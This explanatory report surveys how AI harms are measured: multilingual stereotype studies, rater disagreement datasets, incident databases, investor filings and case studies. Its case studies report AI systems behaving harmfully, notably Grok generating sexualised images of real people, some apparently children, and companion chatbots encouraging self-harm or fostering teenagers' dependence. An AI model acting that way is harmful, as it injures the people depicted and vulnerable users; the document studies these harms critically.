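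On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss. The models answered, but less accurately and with less practical detail. A developer that tracks only refusals would miss this, and so would users, because they never see the fuller answer.

The gap between languages is therefore closing in general knowledge. It looks small in refusals and unsafe answers for Anthropic's models, in the widely spoken languages that the company tests. It persists in open models, and nobody has published enough results to tell for most of the world's languages.

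### Stereotypes that change with the language

The evidence so far suggests that more training text and better safeguards do not remove stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as being an immigrant or having a high income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent the rest. Combining 79 traits with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language.

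Other models then extracted the character's age, religion, job, income and so on from each story. The researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with trait A who have trait B ÷ share of all characters who have trait B

If 4% of all characters worked in finance and 12% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and were unlikely to be due to chance. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

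All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve linked being Jewish with working in finance, and all linked being non-binary with the arts. More capable models did no better. Some of them answer nearly every question correctly on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, but BBQ checks whether a model rejects stereotypes the tester supplies, while the stories a model writes show which stereotypes it introduces itself.

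About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages tested. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. When a model wrote in a given language, it generally produced fewer harmful associations about the majority group among that language's speakers and more about minority groups. A developer who tests only in English would therefore miss many of the stereotypes that users of other languages might see.

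The number of harmful associations did not clearly depend on how much training text a language has, and was highest in Italian and Dutch. More training text might improve a model's refusals in Swahili, but these results give no reason to expect it to reduce stereotypes.

Le Jeune and colleagues regard their counts as minimums, because British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is harmful elsewhere. The study also covered no languages from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. A lift of 2 does not show that anyone was harmed, and some associations reflect real patterns, such as who does administrative work. Such an association becomes a representational harm when millions of readers encounter it repeatedly.

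### What translation misses

A translated test can completely miss some harms, such as caste discrimination. Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia and among people with roots there. Custom has long confined many Dalits, the people ranked lowest, to jobs such as cleaning sewers. BBQ does not cover caste, so even a perfect Hindi translation of its questions would not show how a model treats Dalits.

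Translating the résumé experiments would fail in the same way. The American tests change Emily to Lakisha, but a tester in India would need to change the surname, because many Indian surnames suggest a caste. A translator asked to render "Emily" in Hindi has no reason to do that. A filter that looks for American slurs would also miss harmful questions that seem ordinary. For example, a landlord who asks a chatbot what a tenant's surname reveals about their family may want to know their caste.

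A word can also be harmless in one community and insulting in another. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in some communities is an insult for Asian people who seem too Westernised.

Translation can also invalidate a test. One prompt in the institutes' test concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped would have failed the test for doing something legal.

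Writing tests locally avoids much of this. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried it with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that audits AI systems. Specialists in fields such as culture and language, 54 in all, came together from nine Asian countries (IMDA, *Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). Before the event, organisers and participants agreed on the three kinds of bias that caused most concern in each country (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*). The specialists then prompted four models, including versions of Claude and Llama, in English and in their regional languages. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*).

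Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. Participants were trying to provoke such answers, so the exercise is good evidence of which biases exist but not of how common they are. It also doesn't track change over time, because the next edition had a different subject. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together over 80 people from 14 Asian countries to test whether AI applications leak data.

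Local tests also make comparison harder. If Indian testers ask about caste and Japanese testers ask about something else, a higher failure rate in India could mean that the model is less safe there or that the questions were harder. Developers need shared prompts to compare languages and local prompts to find harms that the shared ones leave out.

### From failure rates to people harmed

None of these tests measures how often people in a country actually meet a failure. That also depends on how often they make the kind of request that causes it:

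failures per million conversations = 1,000,000 × share of conversations with such a request × failure rate

A model can produce more failures in the language where it scores better on safety tests, if harmful requests are more common there. Suppose that in one language, 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request and the model fails on 10% of these requests. That makes 10 failures per million conversations. In another language, the model fails on only 1% of harmful requests, but 1 conversation in 100 contains one. That makes 100 failures per million conversations, ten times as many.

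Researchers can't get the missing share from test prompts, because they choose the prompts for their difficulty or subject. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of public safety datasets, similarly found that test sets largely fail to reflect how people use models in practice.

A failure rate for a language also can't be read as the rate for a country. Many Kenyans use English online or mix it with Kiswahili, so a failure rate for Kiswahili applies to only some of their conversations. A single score for Spanish covers Spain and most of Latin America. In *StereoTales*, the models' Spanish stories were mostly set in Latin America, so they are a poor guide to what readers in Spain would see. Estimating the harm in each country would require the number of people there who use the model and a sample of their real conversations, which developers have but outside testers usually lack.

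## Studies of who decides what counts as harmful

Every harm rate in the tests described so far depends on raters, who judge which answers are harmful. Most raters are people, though language models can also be used. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain that developers use raters' judgements to label training data, reward a model during training and evaluate the result. Developers also train safety filters on such labels. If the raters miss a harm, the model learns to treat the harmful answer as acceptable, and a test built on similar labels counts that answer as a success.

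Most rating tasks use only three to five people per item, and developers usually reduce the ratings to one label by majority vote. Suppose 100 people rate an answer, and only the 10 from one ethnic group consider it harmful. The answer gets the label "safe". If a model gave 1,000 such answers, its measured harm rate would be zero, even though all 10 raters from that group considered every answer harmful. Breaking the results down by group of user would not reveal the harm, because the vote has already removed the group's ratings from the data.

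Small panels can also leave a group out entirely. If a developer randomly selects panels of five raters from a large pool, a group that makes up 10% of the pool will have no members on about 59% of panels. Fewer than 1% of panels will include the three members the group needs for a majority.

### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that Google researchers and colleagues built to study such disagreements. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part has 990 conversations, rated by people from the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, which left 104.

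Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's rating of the conversation was unsafe. Just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied "Great!" and promised to be there when the user returned. In the study, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters called this unsafe. At these rates, a pool of only Black and white raters would have to be more than about 41% Black for "unsafe" to win a majority. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

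Homan and colleagues then analysed both parts of the dataset together, allowing for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse than others. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two combined did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as white men. A pool with the right shares of women and Asian people could therefore still give a misleading result if it had too few South Asian women. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

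*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses a different measure on the 104 American raters:

group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A score above 1 means that members of a group share a view that outsiders don't. No age group or gender had a significant score. White men scored 1.26 (0.218 ÷ 0.173), and white women scored 0.75. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Their score was the only one in this dataset that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the dataset included only nine white men. Agreement was also low within every group, reaching at most 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so no single member's ratings can represent the rest of the group's.

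### Raters in different countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers many more countries. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, received up to four answers from different models and rated each answer on a sliding scale. The models' rankings differed by participants' region. One small Llama model fell seven places among people in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among people in Africa. Chance probably explains some of this, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

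The researchers then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. An all-white group's choice seemed to suit the US population as a whole better than a representative group's choice, but it left non-white people worse off. No model could satisfy everyone. People preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it competed with three others picked at random.

PRISM mainly measures what people like, and people can like an answer that harms them or someone else. Its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

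In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that included both raters' demographics and their countries. Only one of the eight recorded socio-economic status, so there is very little data on whether poorer raters judge harm differently.

The researchers used the World Values Survey to sort countries into four groups, according to whether people's values were more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on security or self-expression. They then counted the items that probably only one of the four groups would call unsafe. A developer who recruited no raters from that group would label these items safe. They made up between 10.9% and 13.9% of the items in the four main datasets, but only about 3% overall under a stricter standard of proof.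 In the largest dataset, only raters from traditional, security-minded countries objected to 289 of the 485 such items.

A rater's cultural region helped predict their ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity. On average, though, it explained less than 5% of the remaining variation between raters. A developer who recruits raters from more countries will therefore find some harms they would otherwise miss, but most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than between regions.

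### How raters change the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between raters carry over into a model's behaviour. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

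The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

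### Language models as raters

Recruiting hundreds of people for every test is expensive, so some researchers ask language models to judge safety from the viewpoint of different groups. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 43,050 samples from the DICES conversations and machine-written additions. They gave each model a prompt and a profile, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25 who lives in a city. The model rated the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

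The study's reliability measure, called intra-class correlation, compares scores across 14 subjects such as violence and privacy:

reliability = variance between subjects ÷ (variance between subjects + variance within subjects)

Its other main measure, demographic sensitivity, is the average squared distance between each group's mean score and the overall mean:

sensitivity = average of (group mean − overall mean)²

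| Model | Reliability | Demographic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.176 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.55 | 0.148 |

Naseem and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation can be scalable and "demographically robust", but their numbers don't support that. High reliability here means a model separates the subjects consistently, and the study includes no human ratings to show whether the model's judgements match anyone's. The sensitivity figures also don't fit the study's results. GPT-4o's widest reported gap is between ages 18 to 25, with a mean of 0.36, and over 40, with a mean of 0.46. By the formula, that gives a sensitivity of about 0.0025, nearly 50 times smaller than the reported 0.119. Elsewhere, the text gives GPT-4o's sensitivity as 0.092.

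The size of the benchmark is also doubtful. Naseem and colleagues give 43,050 as the size of their starting material. That is exactly the number of rows in the smaller DICES set before the removal of careless raters, when 123 people had each rated 350 conversations. The benchmark therefore probably contains many copies of the same conversations.

A more basic problem is that the study treats low sensitivity as good. This makes sense for a model that should apply one standard to everybody, but a model that stands in for different groups should give different answers where those groups disagree. A model that ignored the profiles entirely would get a perfect sensitivity score of zero.

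Simulated raters can also hide disagreement within the groups they represent. Of the 23 Black raters who saw the lynching conversation, about 16 called it unsafe and 7 did not. Naseem and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a model given one profile and one prompt produces a single verdict, which can't reflect that disagreement. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison in which 21 leading models showed much less variety in their preferences than people in five countries did.

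Saakyan and colleagues tested models against human ratings by training two to predict the verdicts of the four country groups and prompting two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to do the same. On the only dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". These were small models, and larger ones may do better. The trained models were more useful for finding items the groups were likely to disagree on, which a developer could then send to human raters.

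### Public input to a model's principles

Raters usually apply rules that a company has written. Another approach is to let the public help write the rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. About 1,000 Americans took part in a project that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *C3AI* (2025) summarises the steps:

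1. Members of the public proposed guidelines for how an AI system should behave and voted on them.
2. The researchers selected guidelines on the basis of the votes.
3. They grouped these guidelines and rewrote them as principles.
4. They trained a model on the principles and evaluated it.

Huang and colleagues found that the resulting model was less biased on nine social traits than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and about equally good at language and mathematics. It tended to reframe questions on contentious subjects positively instead of refusing to answer. The bias result comes from the BBQ benchmark, which models can learn to pass from a single example, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat people in real decisions. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet tested whether a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution.

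The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and the participants could not require it to adopt any.

Public input, like a majority vote, can also overlook what a minority needs. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles favoured by most participants would govern everyone. If 10 people in 100 need a protection that the other 90 consider unimportant, it may never become a principle. A developer could reserve some places for principles proposed by the people most exposed to a harm, but someone would still have to decide who those people are.

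### Harms that should not depend on who is asked

An answer can be dangerous even if every rater approves of it, such as a chatbot telling a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. A varied crowd can also miss harms that specialists notice. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdicts on 350 conversations with those of Google's safety experts. The verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Some of this gap may come from company policy, since the experts also write the guidelines for raters and the questions covered matters such as endorsing brands.

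Homan and colleagues found that raters of every ethnicity were more likely to call a conversation unsafe when experts considered it more harmful, although the size of the increase varied between groups.

Not every disagreement among raters should be preserved. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes, which a majority vote treats alike. Some raters make mistakes, such as judging the user's question instead of the model's answer, and need better instructions. Some rules are vague, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether a teacher may quote it, and the developer should rewrite them. The developer has to decide whose view should count only when raters understand the task and the rule but hold different values.

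Leaving the decision to experts doesn't remove the disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compared three experts' ratings of AI responses about mental health. The strictest and most lenient experts' ratings differed by about 1.25 standard deviations, a large gap, and the differences were consistent enough to suggest that the experts were applying different standards.

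Giving every group a veto could suppress criticism of powerful institutions. Saakyan and colleagues describe a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". All five raters from one group of more traditional countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from a more secular group did. Another comment praised Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from countries that put more weight on self-expression considered it harmful, compared with one of five from a group of countries that put more weight on security. Relying on the latter group's judgment would leave gay people in those countries unprotected. The samples are tiny, but the examples show why a developer needs to know whom an answer could hurt as well as who objects to it.

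*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends getting feedback from affected communities and, where appropriate, keeping disagreements in the data. A developer could do this and still apply fixed standards to dangers such as a wrong medication dose. For insults and stereotypes, it could record each group's verdicts separately and review an answer whenever most raters from the group it describes see harm. The developer would then review an answer that 90 of 100 raters called safe if the 10 who objected were most of the raters from that group.

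## Records of harm from systems in use

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm. Incident records concern real people, unlike studies in which raters judge text or hiring experiments that use invented applicants. They are good evidence that a harm exists, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or who suffers it most, because most of them begin as news stories.

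### How incident databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors check that the report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. They group all reports of the same event into one incident and list who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

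The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated database. It takes clusters of articles from a commercial news service and uses a language model to identify those that describe incidents (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). It had 9,218 incidents when the AIID had 1,460. But articles about the same event can be counted as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, so a lawsuit filed months later may count as a new incident. A third database, AIAAIC, relies on people to select its cases, like the AIID.

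An "incident" can involve one person or thousands. The AI Incident Database's *Adolescent girls* page lists a case from October 2023 in which fake nude images reportedly targeted female students at a New Jersey high school. The database groups 57 reports of the case into one incident, regardless of how many students were targeted.

The databases also contain little information about who the victims were. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident's harms from 0 to 5. The tracker labels harmed parties with terms such as "warehouse-workers" and "airplane-passengers", which don't specify sex, age, ethnicity or income. Researchers who want those details have to look in the news reports.

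### Who appears in the records

In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to identify 1,513 harmed subjects and their traits, with 98% accuracy, from 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Race and sex were more prominent in an early count published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where they accounted for 30% and 19% of the harms that fell unevenly.

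Bogucka and colleagues found that combinations of traits amplified harm up to three times for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Most risk assessments consider one trait at a time, and those that combine traits nearly always use race and gender, so both kinds would miss all three groups.

There are several ways to measure such an excess. One is lift, the ratio that Le Jeune and colleagues used to find stereotypes in stories. Suppose a database lists 1,000 harmed people, of whom 300 are female and 200 are adolescents. If age and sex were unrelated, about 60 of the adolescents would be girls. If 180 of them are girls, the lift is

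(180 ÷ 200) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

A ratio like this compares harmed people only with one another. It can't show how likely a girl is to be harmed, because the database doesn't include girls who weren't harmed.

The presence of political elites suggests that news coverage affects the pattern. Politicians are frequent targets of deepfakes, but a fake video of a minister is also much more likely to make the news than one of a shop assistant. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about adolescent girls, although it drew on some of the same databases. It classified the main harm to the child in 1,331 incidents involving people under 18. Sexualisation was the most common, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation, with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69.

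Jiao and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking of the harms themselves. A fake nude image is a distinct event that a school, the police or a journalist can report, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot happens slowly and in private, and may never produce an event to report.

### How cases go missing

Mengesha and colleagues list six things that must happen before a harm enters a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record of it. The record must reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If a rejected job applicant never learns that software made the decision, the process stops at the second step.

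Small disadvantages at each step compound. Suppose a group of English speakers suffers 100 harms, and each of the six steps keeps 80% of cases. About 26 will reach the database (100 × 0.8⁶). If another group suffers 400 harms but each step keeps only 50%, about 6 will reach it. The second group suffered four times as much harm but has less than a quarter as many cases in the database.

Incident databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to people who speak English and have the resources to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the case would probably not be recorded. The databases are therefore especially poor at showing how harm varies by geography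 and income. A country with few recorded incidents may have safe systems, few systems or few people reporting harm.

The AIID also depends on a small number of people, with 123 named contributors making 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. They made most of these after coming across an article in their ordinary reading. Some use alerts and translation software to find cases in other languages, but this only partly offsets the bias.

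If the bias stays the same from year to year, it largely cancels out in comparisons between years, but not in comparisons between groups, because it differs from group to group. The findings of Bogucka and colleagues are therefore a good reason to test systems for harm to adolescent girls and poor people of colour, but not a reliable estimate of how much more harm those groups suffer.

Companies could fill some of the gaps in these records, but they seldom do. Richards and colleagues found that, since the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tracking responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had a public response from the system's developer or user. They found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individuals do. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incident reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them.

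### Counts without a denominator

Calculating a harm rate requires the number of times people used the system, so even a complete list of incidents would not be enough. Mengesha and colleagues demonstrate this problem by comparing database counts of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, with their own estimates for American users.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
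| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Matching OECD incidents | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among the OECD matches | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated harm rate | 60% | 33% |

The database counts rose six- to tenfold, but most of the OECD matches were duplicates or general articles about the problem. The researchers estimate that harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while conversations tripled, so more people were harmed even as the rate of harm per conversation nearly halved.

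The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and those figures come from deliberately challenging conversations, so the true rates were probably lower in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use rose while the harm rate fell, and a 10% chance that the harm rate rose. The remaining results were unclear.

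The estimates also don't separate users by age. Suppose teenagers had 10% of the conversations and their harm rate rose from 60% to 80%. The overall rate would still have fallen to 33% if the adult rate had fallen to about 28%. Only the companies have the data to check whether this happened.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal action if they mislead them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause. They proceeded in four steps:

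1. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases.
2. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved.
3. A language model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. On a sample of 100 incidents, it agreed closely with a human coder.
4. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

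In 845 cases (44.5%), the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. In 99 cases (5.2%) it did so only afterwards, and in 7 it stopped mentioning the risk. In the other 950 (50.0%), it never disclosed the risk.

| Incidents | Share never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Discrimination, privacy, employment, toxic content and unsafe use | 55–64% for each type |
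| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. A crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, whereas disinformation harms the public, so no single person has a strong claim. Discrimination falls in between, because victims can sue if they find out about it.

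Of 82 discrimination incidents involving companies whose filings did not already list discrimination as a risk, only one led the company to add it. For risks to employment, the figure was 14 of 68.

Before 2024, in 85% of incidents of representational harm, the company involved had never disclosed that type of risk. Since then, the figure has been 3%. But the study counts a risk as disclosed even if the company mentions it in a single vague sentence. In August 2018, Microsoft warned investors that "datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information". That November, a researcher reported that software from Microsoft and Face++ assigned more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to white ones. The study counts this incident as covered by the warning, which Microsoft left unchanged in its next filing. Overall, companies themselves reported only 1.7% of incidents.

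The main objection is that these filings exist to protect investors, so they are the wrong place to look for harm to anyone else. Allmendinger and colleagues accept that an omission doesn't mean a company broke the law, but argue that regulators could make such harms matter to investors by fining the companies responsible. Even then, most incidents would be missing from the filings, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the US securities regulator.

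### Sexualised images made with Grok

Individual cases avoid some of these problems, because lawsuits and investigations can establish what happened without a count of every similar event. Such cases can also be used to examine whether a frontier safety framework would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's framework is useful for this comparison because its criteria are public. Its threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

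In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the victims included ordinary women, celebrities and politicians, and that the images were everyday photographs posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Because Grok posted its images openly, the public can compare the number of harmful images with the total, which is rarely possible.

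xAI, which develops Grok, promised to stop this. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found such images still on the service.

The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and in December Vergnolle still treated it as an unfinished test of the law. The act can apply to Grok because X is a large platform, and it allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's ban on AI tools that make such images took effect in December 2026, after the main events.

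This harm would not have met OpenAI's criteria. It might have counted as "net new", since software that undresses people in photographs existed before 2021 but was not so easily available or used at this scale. However, it would have fallen far short of the severity threshold. Staff could easily have tested for it by giving the model ordinary photographs of consenting adults and asking it to undress them, but no rule required a bad result to delay the release.

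### Teenagers and companion chatbots

In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google, which had close business ties to it. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that both companies had agreed to settle this and similar lawsuits. A settlement can compensate families but leaves no ruling on whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. Other families have sued OpenAI.

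In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% said they used them for emotional support.

Testing single answers could have missed the danger because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, every message in such a relationship can follow the rules while the conversation as a whole makes a child dependent. They recommend testing whole conversations, letting guardians see more of what happens, and requiring the service to get help when a child shows signs of self-harm.

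OpenAI's catastrophe thresholds would not have applied, because the deaths happened one at a time. The company's tests for users under 18 are much more relevant, since they cover self-harm and emotional reliance, but OpenAI has not published a score on them at which it would stop a release.

### Age bias claims against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday. All of them rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. In 2023 he sued Workday in California, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

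Software suppliers often argue that only the employer makes the hiring decision. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

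Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, but the AIID records the case as a single incident. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) includes it among 35 incidents in education and employment, under stereotyping by age, race or ability. To prove unequal effects, the applicants will need to know how often the tools recommended younger and older people with similar qualifications. Workday and its customers have that information, and a court can order them to hand it over.

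No frontier framework would have applied, because these are specialised tools and OpenAI's thresholds don't cover discrimination. The experiments on hiring would not have helped much, since most of them vary applicants' names but not their ages. The main safeguard was a law that lets rejected applicants sue over unequal results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in a court filing in 2024, but in 2025 it told its staff to close complaints of this kind.

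### A health algorithm that underrated Black patients

American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) used the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital to examine one widely used product. The software gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% automatically qualified to be considered for extra care.

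Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the software had treated equally sick patients alike, 46.5% of those who automatically qualified would have been Black, rather than 17.7%.

The software used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness, a practice Raman and colleagues mention, and did not use race. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they could compare the scores with patients' actual health.

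This allocative harm would probably never have entered a database through a complaint. A patient who isn't invited to a programme has no reason to suspect a scoring error, and the doctor may have none either.

After the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. Since May 2025, a federal rule issued in 2024 has required health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

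A frontier framework would have missed this case because it covers general-purpose models, and this was a simpler program with one job. Its tests also look for dangerous abilities, and the program did its assigned job well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion from AIID cases in general, warning that rules aimed only at models could overlook harms that arise when organisations build AI into their work. Jiao and colleagues also traced most of the children's incidents to how people deployed and managed systems. They attributed only 196 of the 1,331 (15%) mainly to the model's behaviour, although their coders agreed only moderately on these causes.

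### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to decide which claims for childcare benefit its staff should check for fraud. The program gave a claim a higher risk score if the applicant was not a Dutch national, and Dutch journalists later reported that low income also raised the score. Families on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay if officials ruled against them.

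The program selected people for checks, but the rules around it made the harm severe. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. A migrant mother with a low income faced several disadvantages at once, which fits the amplified harm that Bogucka and colleagues found for lower-class people of colour.

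The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising each wronged parent at least €30,000. That December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk program. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Families, their lawyers and Dutch reporters had worked on the case for years before it became international news, and in a country with a weaker press the same harm might have left no record.

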